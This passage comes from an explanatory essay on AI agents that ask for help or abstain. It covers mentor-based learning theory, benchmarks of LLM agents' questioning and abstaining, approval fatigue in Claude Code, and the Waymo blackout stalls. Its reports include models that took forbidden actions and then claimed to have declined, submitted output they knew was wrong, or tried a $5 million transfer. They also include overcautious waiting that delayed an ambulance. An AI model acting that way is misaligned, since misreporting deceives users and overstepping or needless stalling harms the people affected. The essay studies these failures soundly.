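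The same exponent gives about 32,000 questions in the first million steps for one measurement and about 534,000 for ten. The query bound also includes the diameter of the region of states that the agent visits, raised to the power n, the number of measurements. If the diameter is 2, this factor is 2 for one measurement and 1,024 for ten, so with ten measurements the bound allows far more questions than there are steps.

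The agent's real regret may be far below the upper bound. The number of questions can't fall as far, because the published algorithm also asks at random, with a probability on each step equal to the average in the table. If a designer plans for a million steps with ten measurements, the agent will ask on about 53% of steps even when every situation is familiar. The designer could lower this rate, but would then lose the published guarantee. By the same arithmetic, the 2024 algorithm asks more often, on 10% of steps with one measurement and 72% with ten.

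A rival that acts alone from the start has an advantage because it asks none of these questions. That advantage may last only hours or days in a simple environment, but in a complicated one it could last as long as any buyer cares about, unless the rival's accidents drive customers away.

The learning is slow because an agent needs many examples to cover a large space, not because it is cautious. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for agents that learn in infinite state spaces where they can recover from every mistake. The cautious agent's main disadvantage against a rival that learns in the same way is that it needs a mentor's time.

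Firms could shorten the period in which an agent needs help by starting it with recorded demonstrations. Plaut and colleagues expect this to improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer need to ask for help across the whole space. A fleet of robots could also share one memory, but a million robots would still take about 300 million years to complete the 10^22 steps in the last row of the table.

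### Overtaking the mentor

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to match its mentor. It can't deliberately improve on him, because it doesn't use rewards and can't discover which of his choices work out best. An agent that always asked and copied the answer would be perfect by its standard of regret.

Kosoy instead compares the agent with the best possible policy. Her mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with a probability above some minimum, which can be small. A fisherman who always drives safely but finds the fastest route only one morning in twenty could qualify as a mentor, but an agent that always delegated to him would take a slower route on the other nineteen mornings.

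Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor's habits. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It also drops hypotheses that become too improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never takes ruinous ones. If not, the agent delegates to the mentor. In this way, it can learn to take the fastest route every morning.

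Suppose the discount factor is 0.999999, so the agent cares about roughly the next million steps. Ignoring constant factors, Kosoy's regret bound is about 0.03, the same as for Plaut and colleagues with one measurement. Kosoy's bound on delegations grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so it is about 32, compared with 32,000 questions for Plaut and colleagues. But Kosoy's worst-case regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. Ten hypotheses multiply it by about 32, to about 1, which is uninformative.

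The number of states must be finite too. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent could then eventually ask about every state, whereas a real agent rarely sees the same state twice. They also argue that updating beliefs over hypotheses is impractical without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's short list of hypotheses.

The choice of standard strongly affects how a robot can compete. Like an imitator, a robot that only matches the fisherman has to compete on price or availability, and it will lose on quality to any bolder robot that outperforms him. A robot that surpasses a safe but mediocre mentor can also compete on quality. Plaut and colleagues' agent is only as good as the expert it copies, while Kosoy's can learn from a mentor who is reliably safe and occasionally excellent.

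### What the mentor has to be like

In both models, the mentor is available on every step and answers before the environment changes. Suppose a robot makes one decision a second and a person needs 30 seconds to answer. Asking on 3% of steps would keep one mentor busy almost all the time, and asking on 53% would require sixteen mentors. Liaw and Plaut (2025) acknowledge in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and they study agents that can abstain instead.

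When help is slow to arrive, Plaut proposes that the agent act cautiously in the meantime, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback policy. A robot can wait on the shore, but a car at speed needs a fallback that someone has already made safe. The theorems don't cover what happens during the wait. Plaut also accepts that asking may become unworkable if there are too many agents per supervisor. He thinks nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, though he recognises that commercial pressure may lead firms to do it anyway.

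The mentor must also be safe whenever the agent asks for help. Kosoy requires this in every state, including those the mentor would never have reached alone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of this approach, allows for "corrupt" states in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable. Plaut and colleagues' proof doesn't require a safe mentor, but their agent inherits the mentor's failings. In 2024, they recommended a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggested that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists.

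The mentor's job becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable. A fast agent may have taken thousands of steps since its last question, and may hand over control in the middle of a plan that the mentor doesn't understand. Restricting the agent to actions the mentor might take helps only if the mentor can also judge where a long series of ordinary-looking actions is leading. The agent could write an explanation of its plan as it goes, but the mentor would need time to read it.

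### Several mentors, some of them machines

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) lets an agent have several mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. If the best value it can foresee drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

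Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes close to its best mentor, or does better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 exceptions in a million steps. The earlier pessimistic agent had no such rate in worlds this general. But like the earlier result, the new one compares the agent with its mentors from whatever situation the agent has already reached, so it relies on the safety guarantee to keep the agent out of bad situations.

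The formulas still imply that the agent will rely on mentors for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the theorem, an agent around its millionth step has a 1% chance of starting a mentor session at each step it takes alone, and each session lasts about 230 steps. Mentors are therefore in charge about 70% of the time at that point, and about 4% of the time after a trillion steps.

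Making the agent safer weakens the performance bound. To protect against an unprecedented event, L must double for every extra bit needed to describe the event. For a ten-bit event, L must be at least 1,024, ignoring constants, and the performance bound is then uninformative for more than 10^20 steps. As with the other bounds, actual performance could be much better. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether designers can find a practical balance between safety and performance, but their exact agent cannot be computed.

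They also acknowledge that the safeguard blocks good outcomes that require superhuman performance no mentor can achieve. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, provided that formal verification (mathematical proof about how a program behaves) can establish that these mentors are safe. They note that researchers would still have to study whether mentors remain safe when they take over in situations that other policies created.

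An AI mentor could answer in milliseconds and serve many robots at once, which would eliminate queues. But Plaut warns that an AI mentor may also misjudge unfamiliar situations. If a firm trained the mentor and the agent on the same data, both would probably make mistakes in the same situations.

A firm with a safe, capable and cheap AI mentor may also not need a separate agent, since it could sell the mentor. The agent is worth having if the mentor costs too much to run on every step, in which case the agent only has to match it, or if the mentor is safe but mediocre and the agent can surpass it. For example, a mentor autopilot that never causes an accident and finds the best move one time in twenty could satisfy Kosoy's conditions, if a short list of hypotheses covered the world it drives in.

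## Do today's AI agents ask when they should, and what does asking cost?

Today's AI agents often guess when they should ask, even when asking carries no penalty. Most run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write code, search databases and operate other software. Such an agent asks when its training has made a question the likely thing to write next. By contrast, the agent of Plaut and colleagues compares each situation with the nearest familiar one, and Kosoy's checks an action against every remaining hypothesis. No theorem covers how well language-model agents choose when to ask, so the evidence comes from experiments and records of use.

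### Gaps in the instructions

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI took 300 tasks with clear instructions and planted 1,131 gaps in them, three to five per task. Half the tasks are programming jobs and half are SQL database queries. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as how quick a pit stop must be to count as one of the "quick pit stops" in a task. Another 36% are ambiguous phrases such as "countries in the Middle East". The rest are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. Reviewers rejected any gap that an experienced engineer could fill with a standard guess, and the researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking.

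An agent can ask questions of a simulated human, which is another language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. On the database tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the databases, but about 11% when it had only the instructions.

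The score for asking is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent asks about and the share of its questions that address a gap, so it is low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four out of five gaps scores only 14.5%.

The table shows how many tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied, then with some of it missing and the simulated human available.

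| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The best scores in the paper's text are slightly different, at 38% for database tasks and 12% for programming.

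The scoring accounts for some of the drop, because an agent that misses one of four gaps fails the whole task. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual 39.3%. Claude therefore asked about most of the gaps in the database tasks, but seldom all of them in a single attempt. On the programming tasks, none of these four models asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

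The models went wrong in different ways. OpenAI's two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, though a task has nearly four gaps on average. In one case, GPT-5.4 had notes stating that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the database, and it built its query on that column anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them hit a gap. Claude sometimes recognised trouble without acting on it. In 20 of its failures on database tasks, it had pursued the wrong goal or invented something, and in 8 of those it had clear evidence that its output was wrong but submitted it regardless. (A language model sorted the failures into types, so these counts are approximate.)

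Newer models do better but still fail most of the programming tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of them, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15%. Such a large jump between two GPT versions suggests that the habit of guessing isn't very hard to change. Trinh and colleagues give no results for more recent models such as Claude Opus 5.

The researchers' training experiment supports this. They trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, on 120 tasks, separately for each field. The model earned 0.3 for each question that hit a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that missed or repeated an earlier hit. At the end it also earned the share of gaps it had found, but nothing for completing the task. In a task with four gaps, each find therefore added another 0.25, and a question raised the expected reward whenever it had more than about a 15% chance of hitting a gap. This encouraged the model to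 ask fairly freely.

On 30 new tasks in each field, the trained model found more of the gaps, wasted fewer of its questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. This is good evidence that training can teach a fairly general habit of asking, but it doesn't show that the habit would survive later training for something else. With only 30 tasks, one task changes the pass rate by more than three points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The method also requires a list of every gap, which a firm won't have for its own unfinished work.

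### Knowing when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when a problem must be resolved before a task goes ahead. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should do one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

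The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 led with just over 59% each. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of those it shouldn't have. Opus 4.7 acted correctly on 76.5% and held back on 79.0%, and it was the only model better at stopping than at acting. It was more cautious than Gemini and scored 14 points lower on the tasks it should have done, but two models from different companies differ in too many ways for caution to explain the whole gap.

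Being better at completing tasks didn't make a model better at stopping. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the other. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved mainly at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping.

A pessimistic agent would be most likely to stop when a mistake can't be undone. The language models showed no such tendency. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of the tasks that only called for a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated bank account had too little money.

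In about 18% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it held back without explaining why, so the user learned nothing useful. In about 20% it carried on as if nothing were wrong, and in a further 2.6% it took the forbidden action and then claimed to have declined. Several models cancelled a passenger's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign. These agents had the evidence they needed, so giving them a way to ask would not have been enough.

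An automated system wrote the tasks, and three human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

### Why an early answer is worth more

The theorems about help-seeking agents assume that the mentor answers before anything changes. But in a long job, an agent may ask only after it has done a lot of work based on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the delay matters by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it at a fixed point in the work, without waiting for the agent to ask.

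The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the instructions left out what to produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use. MCP-Atlas tasks are short jobs that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real software.

| Point at which the answer arrives | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
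|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early helped agents almost as much as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. Missing data had a milder effect, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring. On SWE-Bench Pro, even a very late answer was much better than none. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller ups and downs are probably due to chance.

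The researchers also let three models decide for themselves whether to ask, in 100 sessions of simulated office work each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that asking less is better. But GPT-5.2 and Claude both asked much later than the point at which a question about the goal was most useful on MCP-Atlas.

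### Hard tasks and vague requests

An agent can be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and asking the user mainly helps when the request is vague. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has agents report the two kinds of doubt separately. Before each action, the agent rates its confidence that the action will help and, from 0 to 1, how incomplete the request is. It must ask if the incompleteness rating reaches 0.5.

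Matsnev tried this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, after making half of the requests vague. On the household tasks, the new method scored 73% higher for asking at the right times than a single confidence rating did. But its average score was only 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping, and an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67. A clearer measure is how often the agents chose correctly between asking and not asking. They did so about 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% on shopping, compared with 50% for random guessing.

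The ratings also mean different things in different models. With the threshold at 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about fewer than 4% of the vague household requests and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about roughly 98%. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate by 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the test and method. A designer who wants such a model to ask when it is less than 90% sure must first measure how often it succeeds when it reports 90% confidence.

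Even reporting the doubts made agents less successful. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence report to 27.0% with the separate ratings, and on a set of tasks in simulated websites it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action itself.

### How people respond

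The simulated human in the tests by Trinh and colleagues always replies at once and never gives a wrong answer, no matter how many questions the agent has asked. A real colleague may be in a meeting, misremember the policy or tire of being asked. But a real colleague might also answer a broad question with everything the agent needs, while the simulated one rejects broad questions and supplies at most one missing piece of information at a time. Tests like this can measure whether an agent notices that information is missing, but not whether its questions would leave a working team better off.

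Usage records offer limited evidence on whether agents ask when they should. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones, according to a summary of the study in Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*. About 35% of its stops offered a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. This is encouraging, but these figures don't show how many other questions Claude should have asked.

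As users gain experience, they more often let Claude Code act without approving each step, from about 20% of sessions for new users to above 40% by about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more often, according to the software company Cosmic, so they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Cohen and colleagues had doubts about this kind of mentor, who has to spot the danger in time.

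Having users approve every step may not improve safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

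An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the checker the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. Still, the decline from 17% to 5% suggests that frequent requests wear people down. Business users who switched to the checker also submitted about 25% more packages of code changes. That may be partly because more productive users switched sooner, but it gives some idea of how much constant interruptions slow people down.

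People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. An agent that saves its questions for the larger choices may therefore get better answers.

### When a question pays for itself

Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report and doesn't know whether "last quarter" means the calendar quarter or the company's financial quarter. An employee's time costs $1.50 a minute. Reading the question, answering it and getting back into other work takes ten minutes, or $15, and the delay to the report costs another $5, so the question costs $20. If the agent guesses wrong, someone spends 90 minutes finding the error and getting the report redone, which costs $135, and the wrong figures cause $65 of other trouble. A wrong guess therefore costs $200. (All these prices are invented.)

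Asking pays if the chance of a wrong guess is above 20/200, or 10%. If the answer prevents only part of the loss on average, the break-even error rate is

cost of the question / (cost of a wrong guess × share of the loss prevented).

The experiments suggest some values for that share. About 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on database tasks were about information that was missing, and the others could prevent nothing. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal 30% of the way through the job recovered about a quarter of the lost success, and an answer halfway through recovered a tenth.

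| Situation | Share of the loss prevented | Error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Right question, asked at the start | 100% | 10% |
| 54% of questions hit a gap | 54% | 18% |
| Answer arrives 30% of the way through | 25% | 40% |
| Answer arrives halfway | 10% | 100% |

In the last case, asking is never better than not asking. But in Trinh and colleagues' tasks, a guess fails at least 95% of the time, so asking early would be worthwhile even if a wrong guess were only slightly worse than having to ask.

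A bolder agent has the advantage when its guesses are accurate enough. If asking costs $20 and a wrong guess costs $200, an agent that is wrong 4% of the time loses an average of $8 per guess, which is $12 less than a rival spends by always asking. At a 30% error rate, guessing costs an average of $60, so always asking is $40 cheaper. An agent that asks only when its error rate is above the break-even point of 10% would do better than both, but it needs a fair estimate of that rate, because an agent that is wrong 30% of the time and estimates 5% will keep guessing.

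Expensive mistakes lower the break-even rate. If the delivery robot is worth $20,000 and a call to the fisherman costs $20, it should call whenever the chance of falling through the ice is above 0.1%, so even a robot that is 99% sure of the ice should ask. But a robot that follows this rule will call on most winter mornings, and after enough calls the fisherman may say yes without looking out of the window. If he stops only 5% of the bad crossings, like the testers late in their sessions, the break-even rate rises to 2%, and the robot that is 99% sure is better off not calling. (A yes without a look also takes less of his time, so the true rate would be somewhat lower.)

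## When does holding back do harm?

The robot spends time and money when it calls the fisherman, and sometimes the delay also hurts someone. Suppose the robot is driving along the shore when a skater falls through the ice. The robot has a rope, and nobody else is close enough to reach her quickly.

A cautious robot could hold back in four ways. It could refuse and say that it doesn't do rescues, so that anyone who hears it at least knows to look for help elsewhere. It could wait for a better view of the ice, but a passer-by who sees it parked silently beside the hole may think help has already arrived. It could ask the fisherman what to do, which also takes time but may get a good answer. Or it could choose the familiar action and drive on to deliver the parcel. This is easy to overlook as a form of holding back because the robot keeps working.

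Each of these is harmful inaction if the skater drowns and the rope would have saved her, but with no skater, it might only delay a parcel. The harm depends mostly on how fast things are getting worse and whether anyone else can step in.

### "Do nothing" on a bend

Giving the agent a safe default for when it is unsure may not avoid the problem. In a moving car, for example, it isn't clear what "do nothing" means.

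Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) on a straight road reaches a bend with a radius of 200 metres. If doing nothing means leaving the steering wheel alone, the car goes straight on, and *d* metres past the start of the bend it is about *d*²/400 metres off the curve. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it leaves its lane after about 18 metres, in less than a second.

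If doing nothing means stopping, the car has to brake, and even hard braking takes about 29 metres. The car then stands in a lane where the next driver may not see it until she is 40 metres away. At the same speed and with a one-second reaction time, she needs about 49 metres to stop. Staying in the lane at a steady speed might be safer, but that requires constant steering, and it is the wrong choice if a tree has fallen across the road. A safe default has to suit the situation, but the agent may be unsure because it doesn't know what situation it is in.

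### The pessimist in an emergency

Cohen and Hutter don't give their pessimistic agent a default of this kind, so it has no built-in belief that waiting is safe.

The paper also defines an event by the history so far together with the agent's next action, so "the robot stands still while someone is in the water" is an event, just like "the robot drives onto the ice". If standing still in that situation is unprecedented, then under the safety theorem, the agent is discouraged from doing it.

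In an emergency, this can leave the robot unable to choose, which follows from the definition although it isn't one of Cohen and Hutter's theorems. Suppose the robot can drive onto the ice, throw the rope, stand still or drive on, and has never done any of these with someone in the water. Each option has its own reward-stops model, which predicts no further reward once the robot takes that option. If β is high enough for the worst-case set to include all four models, every option has a worst case of zero, so the robot has no basis for choosing and hands the decision to its mentor.

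Every moment is new in some respect, but the agent isn't stuck all the time because most new events, such as "the robot turns left with a red van behind it after delivering 63 parcels", are too complicated for their reward-stops models to be in the set. "Someone is in the water" is much simpler. The agent is most likely to get stuck when the new thing about its situation is simple and striking, as in many emergencies.

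In the formal model, the mentor acts at once, so the result is as good as his judgement. A real robot has to do something while the telephone rings, and it will probably stand still, which is one of the options it has just valued at zero. If the designers let the robot plan for the wait too, it finds that waiting also has a worst case of zero, so it needs to ask whether to wait. The designers therefore have to choose a fallback themselves to avoid this loop. The delay does the skater little harm if the fisherman answers within ten seconds, but she has probably died if he takes twenty minutes.

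Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's worst-case value drops to zero only finitely many times if real rewards always stay above some positive amount. This doesn't help the skater, because the proof gives no upper bound on the number of drops and doesn't show when they happen.

A less pessimistic agent might do better. At a β of 99%, all four models could fall outside the set. The robot would then compare the options using its more probable models and might well throw the rope. But the safety theorem requires a higher β, which also makes the agent depend on its mentor in new emergencies.

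Drills would help, because once the fisherman has used the robot's rope to pull out a volunteer, the robot has a precedent for throwing a rope to someone in the water and can do it without calling the fisherman. Some models may still treat a drill differently from a real accident. Those models take a few more bits to describe, but a robot with a very high β would include them too.

### Abstaining with nobody to ask

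Some agents have no mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study an agent that already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round, it sees a situation described by *n* numbers and either follows the policy or abstains. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0. As in the work with a mentor, L limits how quickly the results can change with distance. The agent finds out what the policy earns in a situation only by following it, so it learns nothing when it abstains.

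Liaw and Plaut first show why such an agent needs caution. If it always acts in the first round, its expected regret can be infinite, because the first situation might be extremely far from anything familiar.

The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations, at a distance of ln T for a run of T rounds (about 14 for a million rounds), and always abstains beyond it. It divides the space inside into small cubes and keeps acting in each cube until the results show, with an allowance for chance, that acting there loses reward on average. The agent therefore takes risks quite readily in familiar situations, where a mistake can lose only a limited amount of reward. If the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

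This may take a long time. With n measurements, the main term of the bound, averaged over T rounds, is T^(−1/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), ignoring constants. An agent that never acts loses at most 1 per round, so a bound above 1 doesn't show that learning is better than never acting. With one measurement, the main term drops below 1 between 10 million and 100 million rounds. With two, it takes about 10^20 rounds. As with the earlier bounds, the agent may do much better than the bound guarantees.

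Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret if every situation is far from the agent's experience. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, each at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar, and L is 1. Acting might earn 1 every round in one possible world and lose 999 every round in another, and the agent can't tell which world it is in without acting. If it never acts, it misses out on a total of 1,000 in the first world, but if it acts even once, it loses 999 in the second. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent's best strategy is to abstain every time.

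That conclusion depends on their assumption that abstaining is always safe. In their model, an agent that abstains forgoes a reward of at most 1 per round, and its inaction never causes harm. If abstaining could also earn −999, an agent in a situation unlike any it had experienced would have two options, either of which might be ruinous, and no way to tell which was better. This is the "Heaven or Hell" problem again, and being more cautious doesn't solve it.

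Liaw and Plaut state this assumption and warn that a badly designed way of abstaining could make an agent too cautious. The assumption is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays and refers unusual ones to a radiologist, as long as the radiologist has time to look at them. It is also more likely to hold before a task begins than halfway through. If an agent stops after cancelling a passenger's flight but before booking a new one, she loses the ticket she would have kept had the agent declined the task.

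### When every car asks at once

When many agents ask for help at the same time, requests can arrive faster than people can answer them. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they also sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new.

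Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) confirms that cars froze and caused traffic jams.

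The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe the effects. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building, although the first crew had already arrived. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks its staff missed many more because they were dealing with emergencies, but acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

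The delayed ambulance shows that an agent's caution can endanger people who have nothing to do with its task. Each waiting car avoided a small risk at its own junction, but together the cars blocked roads that other people needed. The agency doesn't report whether the ambulance's patient came to harm. The figures also don't show how many of the waiting cars would have crashed if they had crossed without asking.

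Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be enough when cars have different problems at different times, but a power cut gives them all the same problem at once.

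Such a system can fail quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose one operator serves 40 cars, each car asks one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The operator is busy for 20 minutes an hour, and the cars seldom wait. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The operator can still give only 120 answers an hour, or three per car, so each car drives for five minutes and then waits for about 15. The firm would need at least four operators to clear the queue, but on a normal day four operators would each be busy for only about five minutes an hour.

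Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars ask for help. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that the cars have more information when they reach a traffic light that is out, and staff get an automatic alert when requests suddenly increase. This seems sensible, since hundreds of cars were sending much the same request and one answer could serve them all. But it works only if someone recognises that the requests have a common cause, and it doesn't help emergency crews who can't get through by phone. A California law addresses the phone problem by requiring companies, from July 2026, to connect emergency crews with a human operator within 30 seconds.

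The incident shows that a way of waiting that is safe for one car can become dangerous when hundreds of cars use it together. It isn't a good argument against asking for help in general. This was one bad night for a company that reports 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have in San Francisco.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Lawyers and philosophers had a similar argument long before robotaxis. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should take precautions against serious possible harms even when the evidence for them is incomplete. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to its strong form, which would require regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment. He argues that this forbids every option, because regulating an activity and leaving it alone can both be dangerous.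 For example, it would forbid approving a new drug, because the drug might have harmful side effects, and also forbid delaying it for testing, because some patients might die without it.

Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They tend to fear harms that come easily to mind and losing what they already have, so they pay less attention to the risks of leaving things alone. He still accepts special care against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

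Sunstein's objection fits the robot beside the hole in the ice quite well. The pessimistic agent usually avoids the problem because it ranks options by their worst cases instead of forbidding every option that might end badly. But when every worst case is zero, all the options tie, and the agent has no more guidance than Sunstein's regulator.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that he attacks an implausibly strong version. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits worst-case reasoning to certain conditions, mostly taken from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner also requires the possible outcomes to be realistic, so that wild speculation can't block everything. Similarly, the pessimism level β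 excludes models that the agent considers too improbable.

Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. Stopping to ask for help probably passes this test when one car does it at one dark junction. It seems to fail when hundreds of cars do it during a power cut, because they might block an ambulance, which is at least as serious as a possible collision and hardly more speculative.

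These replies make the principle usable for many decisions, including the ordinary choice between the ice and the road, but not for deciding what to do about the skater. Gardiner's version applies only when a cautious option guarantees a tolerable result, and the skater may die whichever option the robot takes. Someone has to estimate which option is most likely to save her, even if the estimate is poor.

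### What developers tell their models

The companies behind today's leading language models don't assume that inaction is safe. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a long statement of the character and behaviour it wants. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says the risks of over-caution are just as real as the risks of doing harm. Because waiting for a person during a long task can take a lot of time, it asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as making choices that people can easily reverse. It says a pause is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive step.

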